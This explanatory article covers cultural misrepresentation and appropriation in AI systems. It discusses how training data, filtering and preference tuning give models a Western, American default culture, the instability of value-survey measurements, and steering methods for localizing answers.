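# Cultural Appropriation and Cultural Misunderstanding in AI Systems

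## What culture, appropriation and misunderstanding mean here

Cultural appropriation and cultural misunderstanding in AI are problems that arise when systems trained on text and images from many peoples generate new text and images. A chatbot may describe a wedding rite that nobody in the region performs, or answer a user in Lagos as though she lived in Ohio. An image generator may produce designs that a particular people regard as their own for anyone who asks. The source community is the group whose art, language, stories or customs a system uses or depicts.

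People argued about appropriation long before AI, for example over fashion shows and sports mascots, and part of the vocabulary comes from those arguments. The rest comes from anthropology, intercultural education and natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Work on culture in natural language processing has grown very fast. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) searched the field's main archive for "culture" or "cultural" and found more than 700 papers from the previous two years.

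### How the systems are made

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers collect an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of what they consider harmful. In the first training stage, the program repeatedly guesses the next word of a passage, and after each guess an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers, called weights, that determine the guesses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, partly on examples of good answers. In the last step, called preference tuning, people judge the model's answers, and the weights are adjusted towards the kind of answer that these raters prefer, or that a second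 model predicts they would prefer.

An image generator learns from pictures with captions. *Mage-Flow* (2026), for example, started from roughly 10 billion such pairs and kept about 1.3 billion. In a typical design, one part of the system turns the caption into numbers, and another part uses those numbers to practise recovering the picture from a version buried in random noise. After training, the second part can start from pure noise and produce a new picture to match a new caption. *Lens* (2026) uses long, detailed captions for its set of about 800 million images, because noisy captions waste training on working out what the words refer to. If a caption says "tribal pattern" when the people who wove the cloth have their own name for the pattern, the generator learns to link the picture with "tribal pattern" and not with that name. Preference tuning can follow, and *Pref-GRPO* (2025), one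 of several methods for it, uses comparisons between pairs of pictures.

Neither kind of system keeps a record of where a pattern came from. Each training example slightly changes a great many weights, later examples change the same weights again, and the finished model consists only of those weights. As *DebugLM* (2026) explains, the explicit link to the data is then lost. *Provenance Networks* (2025) makes the same point about most neural networks, and both papers propose designs that would build in a record from the start. Other methods estimate afterwards which examples influenced an output, but they are approximate, take a lot of computation, and give unstable results when a model has gone through several stages of training. Chatbots that look up documents before they answer are a partial exception. They can cite what they fetched, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes, but not the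 sources of what comes from their weights. A developer may still have the whole dataset but no record linking an output to particular items in it. A generator can therefore strongly associate a people's name with the look of its cloth while nobody can say which weaver's photograph supplied the pattern, or whether the weaver agreed.

### Culture and its stand-ins

Anthropologists have debated the meaning of culture for over a century, and computer scientists now disagree about it too. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024), a survey of 127 publications, defines culture as the ideas, language and social practices that people in a society share and that arise from their interactions. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 300 papers, follows the anthropologist Leslie White, who located culture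 within people, as beliefs and concepts; between them, in how they interact; and outside them, in things such as tools and art. It gives the example of voting, where the meaning of casting a vote depends on whether it happens in a democracy or an autocracy. On this view, even a long list of facts about a people leaves out much of what those facts mean to them.

Researchers need something they can count to test a model, so they use cultural proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for culture. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) found that none of the papers they surveyed defined culture. The papers used two kinds of proxy: a demographic trait that picks out a group (country, religion, language, age, class) and a subject on which groups differ (food, kinship terms, etiquette). A study of Indonesian festivals, for example, uses country as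 the first kind and festivals as the second.

In practice, the group is usually a country or the speakers of a language. Most of the work Liu and colleagues surveyed relies on standard language or country boundaries. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) looked at 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36 percent used nationality.

The reasons for this habit are mostly practical. The big surveys of values, such as the World Values Survey, report their results by country, and text can usually be identified by language but seldom by village or caste. Money is another constraint. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) gathered dishes, clothes, festivals and other items for 29 countries from a public database and a language model's suggestions, but could afford to ask local people for contributions in only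 nine. They also assigned each country one main language, which they concede fails for India and Nigeria.

A single label for a country's culture hides the variation within it. Liu and colleagues ask whether tofu pudding is sweet or salty by default. In China it is typically sweet in the south and salty in the north, so a test that allows one answer for "China" will mark one region's answer wrong. In *TALES*, a study of AI-written stories about India, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers for their city, town or village and, if they wished, their religion, gender and caste, since weddings and daily life differ along these lines. Language labels have a similar problem, because they usually stand for the standard variety and leave out dialects.

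Migrants and people of two cultures fit the proxies worst. Zhou and colleagues borrow a case from the ethnographer Norma Mendoza-Denton, who recorded two Latina high school students from rival gangs. One challenges the other in Spanish. The other tells her, in English, not to bother, because her Spanish "ain't all that". Speaking Spanish here is a claim to be properly Mexican, which the reply disputes. A country label would group the girls together and a language label might separate them, but neither would capture that dispute. Zhou and colleagues also discuss Asian American students who put on a "foreign" way of speaking. A daughter may use it to accommodate her immigrant parents, while two classmates may use it as mockery. One person can hold several cultural roles and move between them within a day.

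In 28 percent of the papers Zhou and colleagues sampled, researchers acknowledged that their proxy was too coarse to capture differences within a group. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating proxies as partial windows on culture, which seems right. A country is the right unit for some questions, such as which currency a picture of money should show. For a health chatbot, Zhou and colleagues suggest that grouping people by how much medical language they understand may be more useful than grouping them by nationality. A score "for India" becomes misleading when it is treated as a score for Indians in general, because it reflects the particular Indians who wrote or checked the questions.

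### Three failures

An AI system can depict a culture wrongly, misread a person, or take a culture's material. These problems are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies.

Wrong depiction is the most familiar fault. One participant in the study by Bhagat and colleagues objected to a story by OpenAI's GPT-4 in which khakhra, a Gujarati snack typically eaten ready-made, was served as a freshly cooked breakfast. A depiction can also mislead when every statement in it is true. This kind of fault is called a thick error when members of the culture notice it. Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) write in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* that "Japanese workplaces value formality" is accurate, but risks reinforcing a stereotype if presented as a universal rule, with no allowance for region, generation or employer.

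Misreading concerns the user, who may give cultural cues explicitly, such as by saying "I live in Turkey", or implicitly, such as through the language they write in or the name of a local shop. A system misreads users when it ignores a cue that matters and falls back on a default culture, the one whose habits it assumes when none are stated. It also misreads them when it infers too much from a cue, such as by giving someone who mentions Turkey advice that suits only a practising Muslim.

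The third failure is appropriation, in which outsiders take or use a culture's material or identity in a way that people consider wrong, though they disagree about why. The material may be a traditional cultural expression, which is a design, song, story or ceremony that a community has handed down and holds collectively.

In an invented example, a woman writes that she grew up in Ahmedabad, in Gujarat, and now lives in Leicester, and asks an AI system for an illustrated invitation to her daughter's birthday breakfast with some Gujarati touches. The system might return a card that is well judged except that it promises khakhra hot from the pan, which gets the food wrong. A second card might get every dish right but add a Hindu blessing and some tips on English party manners for newcomers, when the woman is Muslim and has lived in Leicester for thirty years. That card represents Gujarat accurately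 but misrepresents her. A third card might get the dishes and tone right and pass a check for mistakes, but have a border that closely copies a design that a weaving community (also invented) holds in common and does not let outsiders reproduce.

More and better pictures of the weavers' work would fix a clumsy border, but they would also make the copy closer, so correcting a wrong depiction can make appropriation worse. Stepanyan and colleagues' dataset shows how the two problems get mixed up. They present their native annotators and community contributors as a safeguard against both. But the annotators judged only whether an item was relevant to their culture, and one yes out of three was enough to include it. Their judgments are evidence that an item is authentic, but little evidence that anyone permitted its use. The paid contributors are a better safeguard because they chose to share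 something, although one person's contribution is not a community's consent.

### Levels of cultural competence

The first two failures result from a lack of intercultural competence. AI researchers have borrowed a framework for this skill from intercultural education, which prepares students and professionals to deal with people from other cultures. The field's best-known model comes from Deardorff (2006), in *Intercultural Competence Model*. Ohio State University's *Intercultural Competence*, a guide for language teachers, describes it as dominant in the field. The model is a pyramid with attitudes of respect, openness and curiosity at its base. Above them are knowledge of one's own and other cultures, and skills such as listening, observing and interpreting. These lead to an inner change, in which a person becomes more flexible and empathetic. The top of the pyramid is the visible result,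 which is behaving and communicating effectively and appropriately. How far a person gets depends on how much of the lower layers they have acquired.

Bhagat and colleagues adapt the pyramid to machines. A system must first know about diverse cultures, then apply that knowledge and adapt to differing needs, and finally interact with people or represent them well. A model can know something about a culture and still fail to apply it. For example, it might answer a quiz question about khakhra correctly but write a story in which a character fries it. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024) similarly distinguishes knowledge of a culture from the skill of using that knowledge appropriately when communicating.

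Nejadgholi and colleagues removed everything about motives or feelings from Deardorff's model and two others, because nobody should assume a language model has them. They kept what an observer can see in the text and sorted it into awareness, sensitivity and competence. In one of their examples, a pupil asks a school chatbot why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment. In this scheme, an answer shows awareness if it describes the practices and the reasoning behind them accurately, and sensitivity if its framing does not moralise or treat one side as backward. The pupil then adds that her own community relies on herbal remedies and rituals, and that some people there feel modern medicine dismisses them. The chatbot shows competence if its next answers take account of what she has said and correct any earlier assumption that did not fit, which a test made of single questions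 cannot measure.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. "Competence" in this scheme means only the top level, whereas cultural competence in the wider sense covers everything from knowing a culture's facts and customs to applying them in context and depicting the culture in ways its members find acceptable. Nejadgholi and colleagues complain that other papers use "awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" interchangeably. Chakraborty and colleagues count nine capabilities that researchers are trying to measure or improve, from translation to predicting how a population answers a survey. A claim that a model is "culturally competent" therefore means little unless readers know which ability was tested.

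None of these levels deals with appropriation. A system could know a people's designs thoroughly, use them in the right settings and discuss them tactfully, and still give them to anyone who asked. The closest element in Deardorff's pyramid is respect, in the sense of valuing other cultures. This is one of the attitudes that Nejadgholi and colleagues leave out, though their scheme keeps respectful wording.

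Researchers also disagree about how much cultural competence to aim for. Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, want systems that recognise that cultures vary and can cope with unfamiliar ones, since a good test score shows knowledge only of the cultures in the test. Zhou and colleagues think that general competence is a long way off and that the goal of much current work would be better called localization, which means fitting an answer to the culture that the request implies. A recipe application can suggest local substitutes for an ingredient, but a health application may do better not to guess a patient's culture, because a wrong guess can stigmatise. In both cases the developers have to say who their users are and what the system needs to know.

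## How training gives a model a default culture

Even with no information about its user, a model has to use one spelling or another, name its characters and reflect some view on whether a daughter should obey her parents. Developers seldom choose this default culture deliberately. It comes from the text they collect, the text they discard and the answers they reward.

### Languages and regions in the training data

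Most large language models learn partly from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. English usually makes up nearly half of each month's crawl, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). That is roughly its share of the web as a whole. On 30 June 2026, W3Techs (2026) put English at 49.7 percent of the websites whose language it knew, followed by Spanish at 6.1 percent and German at 6.0 percent. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each make up less than 0.1 percent of a 2026 crawl. Keenable found speaker numbers for only seven of these languages, so the 1.7 billion figure is less reliable than the list.

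A page's region is harder to identify than its language. Common Crawl sorts pages by the ending of their web address, and in 2026 European endings account for 29.7 percent of pages, Asian ones for 8.9 percent, South American ones for 3.0 percent and African ones for 0.6 percent. Another 45 percent of pages end in .com or .net and could come from anywhere. A newspaper in Lagos may use .com, so the true African share is probably higher than 0.6 percent. The share of pages with African endings has doubled since 2017.

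Developers then choose what to use from the crawl, and their choices have often made the imbalance worse. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the training data developers have released or described is often at least 90 percent English, although some newer models, such as DeepSeek's, also use a great deal of Chinese. FineWeb, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, has more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English. Its companion dataset for other languages has a little over 3 trillion words, divided among 1,868 combinations of language and script, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

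The English in pretraining data is mostly American. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms in six collections of pretraining text. American spellings outnumbered British ones in all six, making up from 73 percent in Wikipedia to 87 percent in a collection of books. They also gave ten models passages that differed only in such forms, and the British version was harder for every model to predict. When asked simply for English, models mostly wrote American English, and asking for British English did not always change this. Spelling is a small part of culture, but it is easy to count, and here the skew in the data clearly carries through to the finished model. The skew also matters outside Britain, since schools, courts and newspapers in India and Nigeria inherited British conventions.

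Picture collections have a similar slant. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that datasets with English captions over-represented the United States, Britain and Canada and under-represented African and South American countries, while Japan was the most common country in pictures with Japanese captions. The specialised datasets that language researchers build do little to fill these gaps. *AtlasNLP* (2026) found no dataset explicitly tied to 39 of the world's 197 countries, and ten or fewer for 121 countries. These dataset counts are probably too low, since most datasets don't name a country.

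Machines may also have written much of what the crawler finds in a small language. Suppose that speakers of a language have written 10,000 web pages, and that someone hoping for advertising money uses a translation program to add 10,000 pages translated from English. The crawler collects both sets, and the language detector passes both because it checks only the language, so half of the training text in that language is now machine-written. In English, the same number of pages would be a tiny share of the billions available. The next model learns the translation program's mistakes as normal usage. It also learns the subjects of the English originals, so it may describe Thanksgiving fluently in the language while having learned almost nothing about the local harvest festival. If people publish what that model writes, the next crawl collects that text too.

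Crawl statistics count translated pages as growth in a language, so they do not show how much of its text is translated. Common Crawl is working on language identification and data quality for neglected languages (Skrenta, 2026, *Q2 2026 Update*). Better identification will not help much with this problem, because a fluent translation would be correctly identified as text in that language.

### What filters remove

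The simplest filter for raw web text is a block list, which drops any page that contains a banned word. Other filters are small models that score each page for language, toxicity or quality, and the developer keeps the pages whose scores meet a set threshold. Any of these filters can remove a people's writing without mentioning them if the words or grammar it penalises are common in their dialect.

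African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, is a well-studied case. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used an automatic classifier to search 12 large training collections for it. The classifier flagged between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents in most of the collections, and only 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered strictly for educational content. Even these low figures may be too high. Three native speakers read a sample of the texts flagged in C4, one of the collections, and found features of the dialect in only 23 to 45 percent of them. The share was lowest among the texts the classifier was most confident about. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

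Comparing versions of C4 with and without a block list shows that the list removed about 8 percent of all documents, but 37 percent of those that the classifier had flagged as African American Language. Deas and colleagues then ran 16 more recent filters on equal numbers of web texts in the dialect and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to discard the dialect texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so a learned preference for encyclopaedia prose probably doesn't explain the pattern.

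Loosening the filters would not be enough, because much online text is a poor sample of how people talk. At least 12 percent of the flagged documents in the filtered C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The readers thought about half of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-made, and some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. Most of the filters favoured transcripts of ordinary conversation over lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are online, so a model trained on what remains would learn the dialect largely from performers and advertisers. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may therefore matter more than the filters, which seems likely.

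### What preference tuning adds

Preference tuning could in principle correct some of this. But the process requires millions of judgments, more than raters can make, so a second model, called a reward model, usually predicts their preferences and scores the answers. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers in a dialect, tuning will push the main model away from that dialect.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models on pairs of texts, one in African American Language and the other in White Mainstream English. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4 percent less often on the dialect texts, and they frequently scored the dialect version lower. The first finding is the more serious. A developer may have good reasons for a chatbot to write in standard English, whatever dialect the user writes in. But a reward model that is less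 accurate on a dialect is worse at telling good answers from bad ones there, and nobody wants that. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, see the two stages as compounding each other, with filters starving models of the dialect and reward models then penalising it. (A later section deals with what this does to the people who speak it.)

The datasets for this stage also lean further towards the United States. Nayeem and Rafiei checked 21 public datasets for the later stages of training, and 76 percent of the variant forms in them were American. The figure was 81 percent in the datasets for preferences, reward models and safety.

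Raters are also limited to the answers they see. If a model offers a rater in Jakarta four versions of the same individualist advice, the developer can't learn from her choice whether she would have liked something else. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a survey that avoids this problem. For each of 60 prompts, respondents chose among four model-written answers designed to differ along one dimension of values, such as individualism against collectivism.

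Biderman and colleagues object more generally to training a model first and patching it afterwards, because the underlying associations persist. The dialect studies partly support this objection, since the skew is present before tuning and tuning, if anything, adds to it.

### Measuring a default with value surveys

Training data shows only what a model might have absorbed, so researchers often test the model itself with questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, trust and politics. They ask the questions without telling the model whom to speak for, then see which country's average answers are closest to the model's.

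In an invented example, a model and people in two countries answer two of the survey's questions, which ask how justifiable divorce and abortion are on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Because questions can have scales of different lengths, the researcher first converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, in this case by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9.

| | Divorce | Abortion | Converted | Distance from model |
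|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0.7, 0.7 | |
| Country A | 7.3 | 6.4 | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Country B | 4.6 | 3.7 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5 |

The gaps for Country B are 0.3 and 0.4, so the straight-line distance between it and the model is the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.5. That is five times the model's distance from Country A, so a researcher would report that the model's default resembles Country A.

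Three early studies tested language models for a default culture. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) built a test from World Values Survey and Pew questions, and found that models still represented some countries' opinions poorly when told to answer for those countries. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous et al., 2023) swapped Arab and Western names and other items within Arabic sentences to see which a model favoured. Even models trained only on Arabic defaulted to the Western ones. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2024) put ten survey questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which scores countries on two scales, one from concern with survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. All five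 models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the later models' answers closer to that country's for 71 to 81 percent of countries, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, but did not remove the Western lean.

Newer models show the same lean. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the map study with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, several Chinese models and AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic. Two models refused some questions and were not placed on the map. The other ten all fell in its self-expressive half, and their average position was only 0.39 map units from the one Tao and colleagues found for the GPT models.

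Tao and colleagues blamed the composition of the training data, but the Chinese models' results don't fit that explanation well. Three versions of Qwen, which was trained on a great deal of Chinese text, also scored on the self-expressive side. AceGPT might have settled the question, but it was one of the two models that refused to answer, in its case about national pride. However, Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, so their result may partly reflect the language of the test. I would not drop the training-data explanation on this evidence, but it needs to be tested in Chinese and Arabic.

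People mostly ask chatbots for advice rather than giving them questionnaires. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) therefore gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a clash with a manager, in versions for ten countries. Two other language models scored each reply from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted a survey figure for the country, converted to the same scale. For example, India's figure for attitudes to women's careers is 2.08, so advice to an Indian woman that scored 3.9 would have a gap of +1.82. The average gap over 840 replies was +0.76, meaning that the advice was more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at +1.85. Advice for Japan was more collectivist than the survey figures, with a gap of −0.43. On challenging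 a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the surveys predicted.

Jeripity Venkata takes the Japanese result as a sign that models have learned an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded. That may be right, but the measure of individualism is doubtful because it counts low religiosity and acceptance of divorce as individualist, and so ranks Japan as more individualist than the United States. The two models that did the scoring also agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). The size of the gap for any one country is therefore uncertain, though all three models leaned the same way on average.

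### Whether the scores measure anything stable

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that such scores often reflect the design of the test more than the model. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time and varied only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the answer options or by asking for an option's full text instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data).

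In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20, with later options at an advantage. If both of the model's answers in the invented example dropped by that much, it would move from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.5, 0.5), and its distance from each country would become 0.22. It would no longer resemble Country A, even though the model itself had not changed. As a partial remedy, the same paper reverses the options in half of the trials and averages the results.

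People's answers also change with wording and order. But *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that a model's answer is not a reliable sign of a value if it changes drastically when the question's meaning stays the same.

Khan and colleagues also tried a less direct test, in which models compared job applicants' cover letters rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The models' preferences changed with the length of the rating scale and the role the model played, and asking for reasons before the rating shifted them most. The researchers also retested a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o ranked the countries when it had to favour one side, but chose "no preference" every time that option was available. The researchers could not reliably steer models towards a country's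 views either. Even with an automatically optimised prompt, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another.

Nguyen and Ahmad found similar instability and tried to measure it. For each model and question, they added the spread of answers over repeated runs to the spread over 30 versions of the instructions, then divided the sum by the spread between models. A result above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences the test is supposed to detect, which happened in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 map units, about as far as some countries are from each other on the map.

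This noise invalidates claims in the earlier work that one company's model is a little more traditional than another's, but it does much less damage to the claim that the models lean the same way. The ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so if every model leaned the same way by the same amount, the ratio would be very high even though the shared lean was real. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) provides similar evidence. Reordering the options substantially changed the choices of all six models tested, but no order made them resemble people's choices.

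*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, and tested whether the models' ranking stayed the same when the conditions changed. Scores varied a lot. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 80 percent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57 percent when acting for a user. The ranking was more stable, especially at the top and bottom, and translating the scenarios into Russian changed it little.

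This support is weaker than it looks. Didenko and colleagues did not reword the scenarios or vary the order of the options, although wording and order are the critics' main complaints. Where they could identify the secular or emancipative option, it came second 91.5 percent of the time. A model consistently biased toward the second option would therefore get a stable, high score. They also have no human answers to the same scenarios, so the ranking cannot show which country any model resembles.

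Khan and colleagues argue that narrow tests cannot support broad conclusions, not that the surveys are worthless. The general lean towards Western, self-expressive answers seems real, at least in English, since it appears across different models and methods. A single model's exact position on a map is not very informative unless the researchers also report how far it moves when they reword the questions and reverse the options.

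### Whether a default could be neutral

Moving a lopsided default to the midpoint of every cultural scale would not make it neutral, because the midpoint is also a position, and it may be one that hardly anyone holds. Some models already have something like this midpoint default. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that their answers for all countries clustered near the midpoint on nearly every dimension and differed markedly from the countries' real values.

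Averaging the world's views requires deciding how to weight them. If the two invented countries are weighted equally, a model would be 0.21 from each and right for neither. If each person counts equally instead, and Country B has four times as many people, the model would be 0.08 from B and 0.34 from A. Both weightings are defensible, and choosing between them is a political decision.

A model's refusals also carry cultural assumptions, because each one reflects somebody's idea of what is too sensitive to discuss. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, the Llama model refused to rate homosexuality and abortion but did answer on national pride, while AceGPT refused on national pride. Even GPT-4o's "no preference" between lives in different countries is a moral position, that they count equally. It is a good position, but people who believe they owe more to their compatriots would not call it neutral.

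It is also not obvious that a model should match the average view in the user's country. An Indian woman who asks whether to keep her job after marriage is not asking what most Indians think, and she may be asking because she disagrees with them. The gap of +1.82 in the example above shows a difference between the advice and a national average, but a survey cannot establish whether the advice is bad.

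I doubt that any default could be neutral on questions where people disagree, or even on the spelling of "colour", but some defaults cause users less trouble than others. A model can copy its user's spelling without asking. When the right answer depends on a custom, the model can name the country whose custom it has assumed, so that a user from somewhere else can correct it.

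## Why models fail to apply customs they know

A default culture does harm mainly because models often keep to it after a conversation shows that it does not fit, even though they can produce the right custom when someone names the country. Pumpkins, for example, are mostly green in Japan. When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. They count a model as knowing a custom if it gives the right answer once the prompt names the country.

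### Measuring the gap

Their test consists of questions with two options, typically one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. One question asks for the most common alcoholic drink "around here" and offers rakı and whiskey. Each question comes in English and in the local language, and each of those versions comes with and without an opening such as "I live in Turkey", which makes four conditions. The gap compares two of them:

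gap = P(local answer, English question with "I live in Turkey") − P(local answer, Turkish question alone)

P is the probability that the model gives the local answer. If a model chose the Turkish option 90 percent of the time in the first condition and 55 percent in the second, the gap would be 35 percentage points. The second condition is closer to ordinary use, since few people mention their country before asking about a drink.

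Across seven models, the gap was usually above 10 points. It reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya-8B, a model built to be multilingual. Larger versions of a model had smaller gaps, with 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the 27B version. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the gap today. Putting a single local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", in front of the question shrank the gap sharply for every model and language.

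The size of the gap also depends on the questions. For Gemma 2 9B, naming the country raised the share of local answers from 43 to 100 percent when the question was which city the user lived in. On CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about customs, the share rose only from 75 to 86 percent. Guessing a stranger's city is an odd test of culture, and GPT-4o refused to answer 64 percent of those questions when given no context, which seems reasonable. The formula also compares an English prompt with a Turkish one, so part of the gap may come from the models' weaker Turkish.

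Newer models still treat language as a weak cue to which country a question is about. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 44 questions in 12 languages. The questions covered such things as emergency numbers and drinking ages, and did not name a place. Outside English, about 50 percent of replies included the American answer, compared with the 26 percent expected by coincidence because some countries share that answer. Much of the excess came from the 17.5 percent of replies that gave the correct local answer and added the American one. In 6.5 percent, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a question in French about the signing of "the constitution" got the date of the US Constitution. Training models to follow instructions increased the American share, because the trained models list more possible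 answers and tend to include the American one.

### Finding the culture inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers attached to every token, and the last token's list eventually determines the next word. Activation patching is a way to find out what such a list contains by copying it from one run of the model into another.

In one experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Veselovsky and colleagues ran questions that named the user's country and labelled the options A and B, and saved the last token's activations after every layer. They then ran the same questions without the country and with the options labelled 1 and 2, replacing the last token's activations at one layer with the saved ones. They did this for each layer in turn and recorded how the answers changed.

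The two prompts label their options differently, so the model's answer shows which information was copied. Suppose the options are George and Sergey, and the model picks George, option 1, when nothing in the prompt indicates a country. After a patch in an early layer, it still answers 1, because later layers read the rest of the prompt again and overwrite the copied numbers. After a patch in a late layer, it answers B, because the copied numbers already contain the finished answer from the other run. After a patch at roughly layers 23 to 30, it becomes more likely to answer 2, which is Sergey in the current prompt, so the copied numbers must have contained the country but not the answer. Asking the question in the local language without naming a country had a weaker effect in the same layers.

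If a few layers carry the culture, a researcher can add it there and leave the prompt alone. The tool for this is a steering vector, a list of numbers computed from pairs of prompts with and without the country:

*v* = (average of *h* with the country named) − (average of *h* without it)

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the last token's list of numbers at the chosen layer, and *α* sets the strength. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (0.9, 0.2) with the country and (0.4, 0.3) without it, *v* is the difference, (0.5, −0.1). The subtraction cancels whatever the paired prompts have in common, so *v* mostly reflects the country. With *α* at 2, the researcher adds (1.0, −0.2) to the numbers for each new token as the model writes.

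The table gives the percentage of local answers from Gemma 2 9B, with vectors computed from prompts in the local languages.

| Subject of the questions | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's city | 43 | 80 | 100 |
| The user's name | 61 | 74 | 91 |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 56 | 61 | 79 |
| Customs (CulturalBench) | 75 | 77 | 86 |

Steering closes much of the gap for cities and some of it for names, but little for customs. A vector computed only from questions about names worked nearly as well on most other subjects, so it carries something broader than names, though this can be vague. In published samples, steering with the vector for Turkey produced a description of the dabke, which the generated text placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The vector for Bangladesh produced a description of a classical dance from Tamil Nadu, in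 southern India.

### Why naming the country flattens the answer

Naming the country gets the most right answers in the table, but it also makes longer answers more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the models 24 open requests, such as a short story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 answers to each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. For Gemma 2 9B writing in Turkish, average similarity rose from 0.396 to 0.434 when the prompt named Turkey, but only to 0.411 with steering. Naming the country had a much smaller effect on GPT-4o, whose average similarity across languages rose from 0.317 to 0.324.

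They also used GPT-4o as a model judge, a language model that grades other models' output. It rated answers as more stereotyped when the prompt named the country. This is flattening, the reduction of a culture to a few features that recur whatever the subject. Compared with the answers to prompts that named the country, it rated steered answers as less stereotyped in every language except French and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. Nobody from the countries concerned checked these ratings.

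Naming a country in the prompt can influence everything the model computes afterwards, so whatever the training text most often associates with Turkey becomes more likely in every story. The steering vector is added at a late layer and affects only the words the model generates, so the rest of the processing is unchanged. Veselovsky and colleagues think this explains why the two methods produce different results, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

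Later steering results vary with the source of the vector. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal numbers into more interpretable features, such as one for olives and olive oil. It built a vector for each country from the features that best distinguished that country. Two model judges rated Gemma 2 9B's steered answers more faithful than its answers to prompts naming the country in 48 percent of comparisons, and less faithful in 24 percent. Steering also brought out rarer cultural details. *YaPO* (2026) found the same gap across fifteen cultural contexts and narrowed it with vectors learned through training. But *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), which used vectors for languages instead of countries, raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points and sometimes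 lowered it. Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

### Recognising a background without using it

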